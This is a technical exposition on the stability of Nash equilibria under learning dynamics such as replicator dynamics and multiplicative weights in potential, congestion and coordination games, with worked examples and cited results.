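Squaring $J$ puts $CD$ and $DC$ on the diagonal. These two products have the same trace, and multiplying out the coefficients gives

$$\operatorname{tr}J^2=2\sum_{i,i',j,j'}p_ip_{i'}q_jq_{j'}\,(A_{ij}-A_{i'j})(B_{ij}-B_{ij'}).$$

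Each choice of two rows and two columns appears four times in this sum, once for each order of the rows and of the columns. The probabilities in front are the same all four times. Adding the four products of payoff differences gives exactly $M_AM_B$, so

$$\operatorname{tr}J^2=2\sum_{i<i'}\sum_{j<j'}p_ip_{i'}q_jq_{j'}\,M_AM_B.$$

The argument so far holds in any two-player game. In a potential game, each player's gain from switching equals the change in $P$, so $M_A$ and $M_B$ both equal $P_{ij}-P_{i'j}-P_{ij'}+P_{i'j'}$. Every term in the sum is then a square with a positive weight, so the sum is positive if any term is nonzero.

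The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, and their squares add up to the trace of its square. Suppose the equilibrium is linearly stable, so that no eigenvalue of $J$ has a positive real part. Since the eigenvalues add up to zero, none can have a negative real part either, and each is zero or purely imaginary. Their squares are therefore zero or negative, so $\operatorname{tr}J^2$ cannot be positive. Every $M_A$ and $M_B$ must then be zero, and the equilibrium is weakly stable. If any of them is nonzero, some eigenvalue has a positive real part, and from most nearby starting points play moves away from the equilibrium exponentially fast.

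The converse is easier and does not require a potential. At a fully mixed, weakly stable equilibrium, $A_{ij}=A_{i'j}$ and $B_{ij}=B_{ij'}$ throughout, so all the coefficients in the two linear equations are zero. All the eigenvalues are then zero, and the equilibrium is linearly stable. In potential games, the two meanings of "weakly stable" in Tardos's slides therefore coincide. Such an equilibrium does not attract nearby play at any exponential rate, though, because the first-order terms vanish and the behavior of nearby play depends on higher-order terms.

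The step-by-step rule of Mehta and colleagues is the version of multiplicative weights introduced earlier, and its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a multiple of $J$. The trace of the squared Jacobian equals $k$ plus a positive multiple of the same sum of squares, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which play can move. If no eigenvalue has modulus above 1, this trace is at most $k$, so the sum of squares must again be zero.

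Other discrete rules resemble the replicator dynamics only if their steps are small. Suppose the two jobs multiply the weight on each machine by $e^{-\beta c}$, where $c$ is the machine's cost, and both start by choosing the same machine with the same probability, slightly above one half. In continuous time, their probabilities would return toward one half at the rate given by the eigenvalue $-\tfrac12$. Each discrete round instead multiplies the distance from one half by about $1-\beta/2$. When $\beta$ is above 4, the probabilities overshoot one half, land farther from it than they started, and swing back and forth. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, found that this exponential version can cycle or even become chaotic. If the factor is $1-\varepsilon c$ instead, they proved convergence to Nash equilibria for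 every constant $\varepsilon$ that keeps the factor positive.

### Coordination and matching pennies

In a two-by-two game, the trace formula has one term, and we can find the eigenvalues directly. Piliouras and Schulman (2017), in *Learning Dynamics and the Co-Evolution of Competing Sexual Species*, use the form that the replicator equation takes when a player has two strategies: $\dot x$ equals $x(1-x)$ times the payoff advantage of T over B. That advantage changes at the rate $M_A$ as $y$ increases, and the column player's advantage from L changes at the rate $M_B$ as $x$ increases. At a fully mixed equilibrium,

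$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&x(1-x)M_A\\ y(1-y)M_B&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=\pm\sqrt{x(1-x)\,y(1-y)\,M_AM_B}.$$

Both the coordination game and matching pennies have their mixed equilibrium at $x=y=\tfrac12$, so $\lambda=\pm\tfrac14\sqrt{M_AM_B}$.

| Game | $M_A$ | $M_B$ | $\operatorname{tr}J^2$ | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | $2-1-1+2=2$ | 2 | $\tfrac12$ | $\pm\tfrac12$ |
| Matching pennies | $1+1+1+1=4$ | −4 | −2 | $\pm i$ |

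The two games behave so differently because $M_AM_B$ has opposite signs in them. When it is positive, as in the coordination game, a player's lean toward one action reinforces itself. When it is negative, as in matching pennies, the other player's response eventually reverses the lean.

The equilibrium of matching pennies is thus linearly stable but not weakly stable, because if one player settles on one strategy, the other is no longer indifferent. So the theorem cannot hold for all games. Without a potential, the proof can't go from a nonzero term to a positive sum.

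A counterexample also exists in discrete time, even though multiplicative weights makes the equilibrium of matching pennies unstable. If we change the game so that the column player always receives 0, the profile $x=y=\tfrac12$ is still an equilibrium, with $M_A=4$ and $M_B=0$. Both eigenvalues are now 0 under the replicator dynamics and 1 under multiplicative weights, so the equilibrium is linearly stable under either rule. It is not weakly stable, because the row player would prefer T if the column player switched to L.

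The argument works without an exact potential, as long as $M_A$ and $M_B$ are always both positive, both negative or both zero. For example, doubling the column player's payoffs in the coordination game destroys the exact potential, because the players' gains no longer match a common function, but it does not change any signs. The mixed equilibrium remains unstable, with eigenvalues $\pm\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}$.

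Circling like that in matching pennies also occurs in systems larger than two players with two strategies each. Piliouras and Schulman study two competing species, each with several genes that adjust separately. Each species' genes together determine which of two traits it has, and the species play a game such as matching pennies with those traits. If all the rest points are isolated, the replicator dynamics are periodic from almost every starting point.

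### Unused strategies and more players

Most equilibria leave some strategies unused. Let $\gamma$ be a strategy that player $i$ does not use at a rest point. Near the rest point, its probability grows at the rate $u_{i\gamma}-\hat u_i$, and to first order nothing else affects it, so this rate is an eigenvalue. The remaining eigenvalues are those of the game restricted to the strategies in the supports.

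This has two consequences. First, a linearly stable rest point must be a Nash equilibrium, because an unused strategy that earned more than the average would contribute a positive eigenvalue. At the rest point (T,R) of the coordination game, for example, both eigenvalues are $+1$. Second, the trace argument applies unchanged to the smaller game, because that game is still a potential game and the equilibrium is fully mixed in it.

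The three-strategy coordination game pays 2 for matching and 1 otherwise. In the equilibrium that mixes the first two strategies, each player earns 1.5 and would earn 1 from the unused third strategy. Each player's unused strategy contributes an eigenvalue of $-\tfrac12$, and the smaller game contributes $\pm\tfrac12$ as before. In the equilibrium that mixes all three strategies equally, the eigenvalues are $\tfrac13$ and $-\tfrac13$, twice each. Both equilibria are unstable because each has a positive eigenvalue, even though the second has index $+1$.

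An unused strategy may also earn as much as the used ones. Its eigenvalue is then zero, which linear stability allows, and the theorem still holds. The equilibrium (B,R) in the one-prize game has such a tie. Ties can matter for stronger conclusions. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) removes unused strategies in the same way to extend a convergence result from fully mixed equilibria to quasi-strong ones, in which every unused strategy earns strictly less than the used ones.

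With more than two players, the Jacobian has one block for each ordered pair of players. The blocks that relate a player to their own displacement are zero, for the same reason as before, so the trace is zero. The trace of the square adds up one contribution from each pair of players. Averaging a pair's payoffs over what everyone else does in equilibrium leaves a two-player game, and the earlier formula applied to that game gives the pair's contribution. If the original game has a potential, averaging it in the same way gives a potential for the two-player game, so every contribution is again a sum of squares. Linear stability then forces each one to be zero.

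This is why the definition fixes only one player's strategy at a time. Linear stability depends on how each player's behaviour affects each other player's incentives while everyone else stays at the equilibrium, not on what happens when two players switch together.

In potential games, weak stability is necessary for linear stability, but it does not guarantee that learning leads to the equilibrium. In one three-player game, each player chooses heads or tails, and everyone gets 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 otherwise. All three mixing half and half is an equilibrium. If one player switches to heads, the other two remain indifferent, because each still faces an opponent who mixes equally. The equilibrium is therefore weakly stable, and all its eigenvalues are zero. If two players switch, the third has a clear preference. Under the replicator dynamics, three players who all lean slightly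 toward heads move away from the equilibrium, slowly at first, and end up choosing heads.

### When only pure equilibria remain

In a two-player game, weak stability at a mixed equilibrium requires ties in the payoff table. If the column player mixes columns $j$ and $j'$, then $B_{ij}=B_{ij'}$ for every row $i$ that the row player uses. The column player therefore cannot mix if their payoffs within each row are all different. Likewise, the row player cannot mix if their payoffs within each column are all different. When both conditions hold, every weakly stable equilibrium is pure, and it is strict because no deviation gives the same payoff.

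Both conditions are necessary. Suppose both players get 2 at (T,L), 1 at (T,R), 2 at (B,L) and 0 at (B,R). The payoffs differ within each row, but T and B give the same payoff against L. If the column player chooses L and the row player mixes T and B, their strategies form a mixed equilibrium that is weakly stable.

Mehta and colleagues used the result to study evolution in haploid organisms, which carry a single copy of each gene. In their model, each gene is a player, its variants are the strategies, and every player's payoff is the organism's fitness. A mixed equilibrium is a population in which several variants of a gene coexist. Random two-player games of this type have, on average, exponentially many mixed equilibria, but with probability 1 none of them is weakly stable, because a random payoff table has no ties within a row or column. The number of mixed equilibria is therefore not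 evidence that diversity will persist.

Even infinitely many mixed equilibria do not change this. Mehta and colleagues give the following example.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |
| M | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| B | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

When the column player plays L and R with equal probability, every row gives the row player 2.5. The column player is indifferent between L and R if the row player plays T with some probability $t$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$, M with probability $(1+2t)/4$, and B otherwise. Each such $t$ gives an equilibrium, but none is weakly stable, because the row player always plays M with positive probability, and the column player would prefer L if the row player switched entirely to M. Only the two pure equilibria, (T,R) and (M,L), are weakly stable.

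The argument about ties does not require a potential, but a game without one may have no weakly stable equilibrium. Matching pennies is an example, because its payoffs satisfy both conditions and it has no pure equilibrium. A potential game always has a weakly stable equilibrium, since a pure profile that maximizes the potential is one.

With three or more players, distinct payoffs no longer rule out mixed weakly stable equilibria. In the game with heads and tails, every switch by a single player changes that player's payoff from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so a player never compares two equal payoffs. Half-and-half mixing is still weakly stable, because the payoffs tie once we average over the third player's choice.

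Counting equations suggests that such cases are rare. Suppose $r$ players each mix two strategies in a potential game, which gives $r$ unknown probabilities. Equilibrium requires one indifference condition per player, and weak stability adds one per pair of players, for a total of $r+r(r-1)/2$ equations. With two or more randomizing players, there are more equations than unknowns. With only one, the single equation does not contain the unknown, because a player's own probabilities do not affect whether their strategies tie. The game with heads and tails satisfies six equations in three unknowns only because it is so symmetrical.

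In a congestion game, the count is suggestive but is not a proof, because a few resource costs determine all the payoffs, so the equations are not obviously independent. Kleinberg and colleagues used algebraic geometry to prove that in almost all congestion games every weakly stable equilibrium is pure, whatever the number of players.

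## Which equilibria learning reaches in congestion and coordination games

In a potential game, play that starts near a linearly unstable equilibrium usually moves away from it. But play that starts farther away might still reach it, and a game can have infinitely many unstable equilibria, each with its own paths leading to it. Panageas and Piliouras addressed both possibilities for two classes of games, then measured what share of starting points leads to each of the remaining equilibria.

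### From eigenvalues to starting points

The main tool is the center-stable manifold theorem. Running the replicator dynamics for one unit of time defines a map from the space of profiles to itself. If $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of the dynamics at a rest point, then $e^{\lambda}$ is an eigenvalue of the map's Jacobian there, and its modulus is above 1 exactly when $\lambda$ has a positive real part. By the theorem, every rest point has a ball $B$ around it and a smooth surface $W$ through it such that any profile whose future trajectory stays in $B$ lies on $W$. The dimension of $W$ is the number of eigenvalues of the map's Jacobian with modulus at most 1. An unstable rest point has at least one eigenvalue with modulus above 1, so $W$ has fewer dimensions than the space of profiles and therefore has zero volume. At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, $W$ is a piece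 of the line $x+y=1$.

If play converges to an unstable rest point, then after some whole number $n$ of time units it has entered $B$ for good, so at that moment it lies on $W$. The starting point therefore belongs to the set we get by running $W$ backwards for $n$ units. This set has measure zero because $W$ does and running the dynamics backwards is a smooth operation. These sets, one for each $n$, cover the whole basin of the rest point, including the parts far away from it. Since there are only countably many of them, the basin also has measure zero.

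### When rest points form a continuum

This settles the question for games with finitely many unstable rest points, but even simple congestion games can have a continuum of them. Suppose four jobs choose among four identical machines A, B, C and D, and the cost of a machine is the number of jobs on it. Job 1 chooses A with probability $a$ and otherwise B, job 2 chooses B with probability $b$ and otherwise C, job 3 chooses C with probability $1-a$ and otherwise D, and job 4 chooses D with probability $1-b$ and otherwise A. Each job then expects the same cost on both of its machines. When $a$ and $b$ are close to one half, this cost is about 1.5, compared with about 2 on the other machines, so every such pair $(a,b)$ gives an equilibrium. None of these equilibria is weakly stable, because two randomizing jobs share each machine.

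Each of these equilibria has a basin of measure zero, but there are uncountably many of them, and an uncountable union of such sets can have positive measure. A square, for example, is a union of vertical segments that each have zero area. Panageas and Piliouras solved this problem with Lindelöf's lemma, which guarantees that countably many of the balls around the unstable rest points cover all of those points. If play converges to an unstable point $q$, one of the chosen balls contains $q$, although its centre may be a different rest point. Play eventually stays in that ball and so lies on the ball's surface $W$. This leaves only countably many surfaces and countably many times, so the earlier argument applies.

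The argument requires play to converge to a single point, but the potential guarantees only that play approaches the set of rest points. Play might drift forever along a continuum of rest points, entering and leaving each ball infinitely often.

To rule out such drift, let $q$ be a profile that play approaches arbitrarily closely at some sequence of times, and measure the distance from the current profile $p$ to $q$ by the relative entropy

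$$I(p)=\sum_{i,\gamma}q_{i\gamma}\ln\frac{q_{i\gamma}}{p_{i\gamma}},$$

which is zero only at $p=q$. The calculation is short if two players share a common payoff $P$ and $q$ is a fully mixed equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamics, $I$ changes at a rate of $2P(p)$ minus two cross terms: the payoff when the row player uses $q$ and the column player uses $p$, and the payoff when they do the reverse. Against an opponent who plays $q$, every strategy earns the same, so both cross terms equal $P(q)$. Hence

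$$\frac{dI}{dt}=2\bigl(P(p)-P(q)\bigr).$$

$P$ rises along the path towards its value at $q$, so the right-hand side is negative and the distance to $q$ always falls. Play comes arbitrarily close to $q$ at some times, so it must converge to $q$.

If $q$ leaves some strategies unused, Panageas and Piliouras add to $I$ a multiple of the probability that $p$ gives to strategies that do worse than average at $q$. The sum then falls once play is near $q$. The proof also covers linear congestion games, where the cost of a resource is a constant plus a multiple of its number of users. In these games a player's expected cost is a sum of terms that each involve at most one other player, so the roles of $p$ and $q$ can be exchanged as in the calculation above. Nonlinear costs can bring in products of several players' probabilities, and then the exchange fails.

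The resulting theorem covers linear congestion games and network coordination games. In a network coordination game, each player is a node of a graph and plays a common-payoff game with every neighbour, using the same strategy against all of them. In both classes, the replicator dynamics converge to a rest point from every starting point, and for all but a measure-zero set of starting points, that rest point is a weakly stable Nash equilibrium. The same holds in any other congestion game where play always converges to a point, for example if the rest points are isolated.

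A weakly stable equilibrium may attract no interior starting point, as with (B,R) in the one-prize game. The theorem gives no estimate of how long play takes to leave the neighbourhood of an unstable equilibrium. In the coordination game, displacement from the line $x+y=1$ grows like $e^{t/2}$, so even play that starts a millionth away from the line leaves the neighbourhood of the mixed equilibrium after about 28 units of time.

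### The stag hunt

Many games have several weakly stable equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on where they start. Panageas and Piliouras calculated exactly which starting points lead to each equilibrium (its basin of attraction) in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
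| Hare | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both pure equilibria are strict. (Stag, Stag) has the higher payoff, but Hare is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to choose Stag or Hare, with an expected payoff of 3 against 2.5. In a symmetric game of this kind, that makes (Hare, Hare) the risk-dominant equilibrium, a term John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced. The game also has a mixed equilibrium in which each hunter chooses Stag with probability $\tfrac23$.

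Let $x$ and $y$ be the two probabilities of choosing Stag. The replicator equations are

$$\dot x=x(1-x)(3y-2),\qquad \dot y=y(1-y)(3x-2).$$

Along any path, $x^2(1-x)$ and $y^2(1-y)$ grow or shrink at the same proportional rate, so their ratio never changes. At the mixed equilibrium the ratio is 1, and it must therefore be 1 along every path that converges there. This leaves two curves. One is the diagonal $x=y$, along which play moves away from the mixed equilibrium. The other is

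$$y=\tfrac12\Bigl(1-x+\sqrt{1+2x-3x^2}\Bigr),$$

along which play moves towards it. This second curve separates the two basins. The area below it, which belongs to (Hare, Hare), is

$$\frac{9+2\sqrt3\,\pi}{27}\approx 0.7364.$$

The remaining 0.2636 belongs to (Stag, Stag). Earlier theory had shown only that the risk-dominant equilibrium attracts at least half of the starting points.

### Average and worst-case inefficiency

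Once the basins are known, one can weight each equilibrium by the size of its basin. Panageas and Piliouras use these weights to define an average price of anarchy, which replaces the worst equilibrium with the expected outcome from a uniformly random starting profile. They give these values:

| Game | Average | Worst pure equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ jobs on $n$ identical machines | 1 | 1 | order of $\log n/\log\log n$ |
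| Identical jobs, machines with linear costs | 1 to 1.5 | 1 | at least order of $\log n/\log\log n$ |
| Coordination with prizes 1 and $w$ | 1.15 to 1.21 | order of $w$ | order of $w$ |
| The same game on a star | 1.15 to 1.42 | order of $w$ | order of $w$ |

In the two machine games, the cost of an outcome is the cost of the busiest machine. With identical machines, every weakly stable equilibrium gives each job its own machine, so the average is 1. With other linear costs, the average can exceed 1 only if some mixed equilibrium is weakly stable, because every pure equilibrium is optimal by this measure. Panageas and Piliouras prove that the average is 1 for almost all linear costs.

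In the third game, both players get 1 if they both choose the first strategy, $w$ if they both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. When $w$ is large, players who settle on the first strategy lose nearly all of the achievable payoff, but play rarely ends there. Panageas and Piliouras fit polygons inside the basins of attraction and find that the better equilibrium attracts at least $w/(w+1)$ of the starting points. The average price of anarchy is therefore at most $(w^2+w)/(w^2+1)$, which peaks at about 1.21. The figures in the table bound the worst case over all values of $w$.

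In the star version, one central player has to coordinate with many others at once. The mixed equilibria form a continuum and are all unstable. The bound of 1.42 holds for any prize and any number of players. The proof requires one quantity for each outer player that stays constant along each path, like the ratio in the stag hunt.

These low averages are partly due to the choice of games. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium with the larger basin is the less efficient one, and the average price of anarchy is about 1.79, compared with 2.5 for the worst equilibrium. Subtracting 4 from a player's payoff whenever the other player chooses Stag turns this game into the coordination game with $w=2$. The subtraction does not change either player's gain from switching, so the paths and basins stay the same, but the equilibrium with the larger basin becomes the more efficient one and the average falls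 to about 1.15. The replicator dynamics respond to differences between a player's own payoffs, which are a poor guide to the players' total payoff.

All these figures also depend on the uniform distribution of starting points, which Panageas and Piliouras chose to represent ignorance of the players' initial beliefs. Their definition allows any other distribution.

### Discrete steps and genetic diversity

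Learning in practice proceeds in rounds, which makes the argument based on running the dynamics backwards harder to apply. The replicator dynamics can always run backwards, but a discrete rule might map a whole region of profiles onto a surface that leads to an unstable equilibrium.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved their discrete-time result for small learning rates. According to Mehta and colleagues, Kleinberg's group added noise to the process to simplify the stability analysis. Noise also helps because players who use multiplicative weights usually start with equal weights on all strategies. If $n$ jobs do this with $n$ identical machines, they start exactly at the uniform mixed equilibrium. Without noise, an update based on expected costs would leave them there, even if the starting points that lead to this equilibrium have measure zero.

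Mehta and colleagues removed the noise for two-player games with a common payoff. They used the version of multiplicative weights introduced at the start, with a learning rate small enough to keep every factor positive. Treating the two players as halves of a single population turned the process into one that Losert and Akin studied in 1983. Losert and Akin proved that this process converges to a point from every starting point and that its update map has a smooth inverse. The argument for almost all starting points requires both properties.

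The learning rule therefore reaches a weakly stable equilibrium from all but a measure-zero set of starting points. If the payoff table has no ties within a row or column, that equilibrium is pure, even if the game also has mixed equilibria.

In the genetic model of the previous section, the rule describes how the frequencies of gene variants change from one generation to the next when selection is weak. The theorem then means that selection alone eventually eliminates all but one variant of each gene in a haploid species. Biologists widely believed this, but a 2014 commentary that Mehta and colleagues quote reported finding no formal proof.

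The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the diversity of real populations. Piliouras and Schulman list possible explanations, including mutation, the formation of new species, unrealistic assumptions, and a "long run" that exceeds geological time. They favour competition between species, which produces the cycles described earlier.

### Large steps

The linear variant of multiplicative weights, with factor $1-\varepsilon c$, and the exponential variant, with factor $(1-\varepsilon)^c$, are nearly the same when the steps are small. Palaiopanos and colleagues found that with large constant steps, the linear variant still converges in congestion games, but the exponential variant may not.

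Their proof for the linear variant relies on an inequality that Baum and Eagon discovered, which also underlies a standard method for fitting hidden Markov models. Let $Q$ be a polynomial in the players' probabilities with no negative coefficients. If one multiplies each probability by the corresponding partial derivative of $Q$ and rescales, then $Q$ increases unless the profile is already at rest. Palaiopanos and colleagues choose a $Q$ that equals a constant minus the expected potential, and write the constant so that the partial derivative for strategy $\gamma$ of player $i$ is $1/\varepsilon_i-c_{i\gamma}$. The Baum–Eagon update is then

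$$p_{i\gamma}\,\frac{1/\varepsilon_i-c_{i\gamma}}{1/\varepsilon_i-\hat c_i},$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the player's average cost. This is exactly the linear rule. The expected potential therefore falls in every round, in every congestion game, even if each player has a different learning rate. If the rest points are isolated, play converges to a Nash equilibrium from every interior start.

The theorem does not establish which Nash equilibrium the players reach. If two jobs start with the same probabilities on two identical machines, their probabilities stay equal to each other, so the linear rule takes them to the unstable equilibrium at one half. Regret matching, another learning rule, plays each action with a probability proportional to the player's accumulated regret at not having played it. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) studies whether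 this rule approaches points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for an optimum. In a potential game, these points are the Nash equilibria, including the unstable ones.

Palaiopanos and colleagues study the exponential variant with $\beta=5$ on the previous section's example, in which two jobs overshoot one half. If both jobs start with the same probability of choosing the first machine, then for almost every such probability they end up alternating between about 0.855 and 0.145. With unequal machines and even larger steps, there are cycles of every length and uncountably many starts from which play never settles into a cycle. They prove this by finding a cycle of length three, which implies chaos by a theorem of Li and Yorke.

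These examples depend on the two jobs starting with identical probabilities. Let $A=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $B=\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$ be the log-odds of choosing the first machine. In the example with identical machines, each round adds $5-10y$ to $A$ and $5-10x$ to $B$, so the gap changes by

$$(A-B)_{\text{new}}-(A-B)_{\text{old}}=10(x-y).$$

If $x$ and $y$ differ at the start, the gap between them keeps its sign and widens until each job has a machine to itself. The same happens in the chaotic example, where the factor is 24 instead of 10. In both games, cycles and chaos therefore occur only from a measure-zero set of starting points. Identical starts are still quite plausible if both players run the same program with the same default settings.

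In the extreme case, each player switches completely to a best reply in every round. Two jobs that start on the same machine will then move back and forth together forever. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) studies how likely such players are to reach an equilibrium when the potential is random.

### What players can observe

The 2009 theorem also assumes that each player can work out what every unused strategy would have cost against the others' current strategies, as Chen and Lu (2016) point out in *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games*. A driver, however, usually learns only how long the chosen route took. Estimates of the other costs can be right on average but so noisy that a single update moves in nearly the opposite direction to the correct one. Chen and Lu therefore have players keep their strategies fixed for a whole episode, try every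 option often enough to average out the noise, and only then update. Play then converges quickly, but to an approximate equilibrium whose error can be large in general.

Later algorithms need less information or converge faster. In *Convergence to Equilibrium of No-regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Cevher, Dadi and colleagues keep weights on individual resources rather than whole strategies, because the number of resource combinations can be enormous. If the game has a strict equilibrium, their version of exponential weights can converge to it almost exponentially fast. They also give a rule for players who observe only their own total cost, which reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of rounds polynomial in the numbers of players and resources.

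### Learning the mixed equilibrium on purpose

One can also design a learning rule that leads to a mixed equilibrium. Chen and Lu describe a second paper by Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos, on load balancing, in which all players share one mixed strategy and update it together. That strategy converges to a symmetric equilibrium of a version of the game with infinitely many tiny players. Because the players' strategies must stay identical, they cannot move in the directions in which the mixed equilibrium is unstable.

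Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, obtain a similar effect without requiring the players to start out identical or to exchange their strategies. The game with two jobs and two identical machines shows how. Let $u=x-\tfrac12$ and $v=y-\tfrac12$. If a machine's cost is the number of jobs on it, the expected potential is

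$$\Phi=\tfrac52+2uv.$$

This is a cost, so learning moves downhill. The potential rises if both jobs shift towards the same machine and falls if they shift in opposite directions, so the mixed equilibrium at $u=v=0$ is a saddle point. Michou and colleagues add a penalty for disagreement, proportional to the squared distance between each player's probabilities and the average of all players. In this game the penalty is $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(u-v)^2$, where $\rho$ sets its strength, and the total becomes

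$$\tfrac52+\tfrac12(u+v)^2+\tfrac{\rho-1}{2}(u-v)^2.$$

When $\rho$ is greater than 1, the saddle becomes a minimum. The penalty and its slope are zero whenever the players agree, so this point is still an equilibrium of the original game.

Michou and colleagues prove this for all congestion games in which the players have the same strategies available and each resource's cost strictly increases with its number of users. Such a game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in terms of how often each resource is used, and a large enough penalty makes it the only minimum. Players know the number of other players and observe the cost and load of the resources they choose, so they can estimate how far they are from the average. From any starting point, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium after $t$ rounds is of order $t^{-2/3}$, and the most a player could expect to gain by deviating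 is of order $t^{-1/3}$.

This doesn't contradict the theorems about weak stability, because players who follow the new rule respond to their own costs but also move towards the average behaviour, even when doing so raises their cost. The equilibrium they reach can be inefficient. With $n$ jobs and $n$ identical machines, it is the uniform mixture, which weak stability rules out.

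## Whether any mixed equilibrium can be learned in general games

Michou and colleagues could make learning settle on a mixed equilibrium because congestion games have a potential to which they could add a penalty. Most games have no potential, and some, like matching pennies, have no pure equilibrium either. One view is that learning can settle only on strict equilibria, so it never settles in games without a pure equilibrium. The opposing view is that this conclusion depends on requiring asymptotic stability, and that some mixed equilibria meet a weaker standard.

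### Conserved volume

The Jacobian of the replicator dynamics has trace zero at a fully mixed equilibrium of any game, so the first step of the trace argument does not need a potential. Nearby play therefore cannot converge to the equilibrium exponentially fast, because every eigenvalue would then have a negative real part and the trace would be negative. Vincent Crawford made a similar argument against mixed equilibria in 1985, and others have repeated it for many learning rules.

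The argument leaves a gap because, if all the eigenvalues are zero or purely imaginary, the higher-order terms might still move play slowly towards the equilibrium. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) closed this gap in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* for a large family of rules called follow the regularized leader. Under these rules, each player keeps a score for each pure strategy, which is the total it would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mixed strategy with the highest expected score minus a penalty, the regularizer, which discourages early commitment to one strategy. With an entropy penalty, the rule is the replicator dynamics in continuous time and exponential multiplicative weights in discrete rounds. A quadratic penalty gives a rule that can drop a strategy completely in finite time.

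Matching pennies shows how the proof works. Let $A=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $B=\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$ be the players' log-odds of choosing T and L. The replicator dynamics become

$$\dot A=4y-2,\qquad \dot B=2-4x.$$

The speed of $A$ depends only on $y$, so all points with the same $B$ move sideways together. All points with the same $A$ likewise move up or down together. These motions can shear a region of the plane, but they cannot change its area. The mixed equilibrium therefore cannot attract a whole neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood's area would have to shrink to zero.

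The same holds for every finite game and every rule in the family, because the growth of a player's scores depends only on what the others do. Volume in the space of scores therefore stays constant, so no fully mixed equilibrium can be asymptotically stable. The argument does not apply to a strict equilibrium, because it lies infinitely far out in that space. Near (T,L) in the coordination game, a region can keep its area in log-odds while the corresponding probabilities all approach 1.

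An equilibrium may also leave some strategies unused. Under the replicator dynamics, one can again restrict the game to the strategies in use, where the equilibrium is fully mixed and cannot attract play. Flokas and colleagues used a different argument for penalties like the quadratic one, under which the unused strategies disappear in finite time. They assume that every unused strategy earns strictly less than the used ones, which holds in almost all games. With that assumption, only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under any rule in the family.

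An attracting set can also be larger than a point, such as a cycle. For penalties like entropy, which become infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, every asymptotically stable set contains a pure profile. The circles in matching pennies contain no pure profile, and they are not attracting because a slight push moves play onto a neighbouring circle, where it stays.

### Learning from noisy payoffs

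These results assume continuous time and exact knowledge of expected payoffs. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) studied the same family of rules in discrete rounds with imperfect information. In one version, players learn after each round what every strategy would have earned against the others' actual choices, as a driver might from a navigation app. In the other, they see only their own payoff and estimate the rest by dividing that payoff by the probability of the strategy they chose. They also explore all strategies a little to keep the estimates from varying too much.

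Because a run of bad luck can drive play away from any equilibrium, Giannou and colleagues require stability only with high probability. An equilibrium is stable in this sense if, for any desired confidence level, play that starts close enough stays close and converges to it with at least that probability. In generic games with suitably small steps, an equilibrium is stable in this sense if and only if it is strict. This holds in both versions, even though players have less information in one of them.

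Suppose both players in matching pennies use exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and start exactly at the mixed equilibrium. If the column player chooses L, the row player sees that T would have earned 1 and B would have lost 1. The score of T rises by 0.2 relative to that of B, and the probability of T increases from 0.5 to about 0.55. At a strict equilibrium, a score change of the same size has little effect. If a player chooses the equilibrium strategy with probability 0.999, a 0.2 drop in its relative score lowers that probability only to about 0.9988, and later payoffs soon reverse the drop.

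The proof for mixed equilibria generalizes this example. Play can stay within a tiny distance of the equilibrium only if the payoffs that a player observes for any two strategies in the support are nearly equal in every round. With noisy observations, there is always some chance that they are not. This establishes instability for every learning rate, but only in the rather weak sense that a single round can move play out of a neighbourhood whose size is proportional to the learning rate. The proof does not show how far play then moves, and with a small learning rate players might stay near a mixed equilibrium for a long time.

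### What no uncoupled rule can do

The rules above are all uncoupled, meaning that no player's updates depend on the other players' payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. An argument in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) shows the source of the difficulty.

In matching pennies, a small change in the column player's payoffs moves the equilibrium value of $x$ slightly away from $\tfrac12$. The equilibrium value of $y$ stays at $\tfrac12$ because it depends only on the row player's payoffs. The row player's rule also stays the same, since it cannot depend on the column player's payoffs. For play to rest at the equilibrium after any such change, $\dot x$ must be zero at $y=\tfrac12$ for every $x$ near $\tfrac12$. So $\dot x$ does not vary with $x$ there, and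 by the same reasoning $\dot y$ does not vary with $y$. The trace is again zero, this time for every smooth uncoupled rule, so play cannot converge exponentially fast.

The reasoning also assumes that players have no memory beyond their current strategies and that play comes to rest exactly at the equilibrium of every nearby game. Each positive result below drops one of these assumptions. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem also does not rule out uncoupled rules that work in a limited class of games, as the replicator dynamics do in potential games.

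In 2023 Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove proved a theorem that does not require the learning rule to be uncoupled, so it applies even when players take one another's payoffs into account. As Toonsi and Shamma describe it, there are games in which any learning dynamics will fail to reach equilibrium from some starting point. The theorem guarantees only one such starting point, so it does not exclude a rule that reaches equilibrium from almost everywhere.

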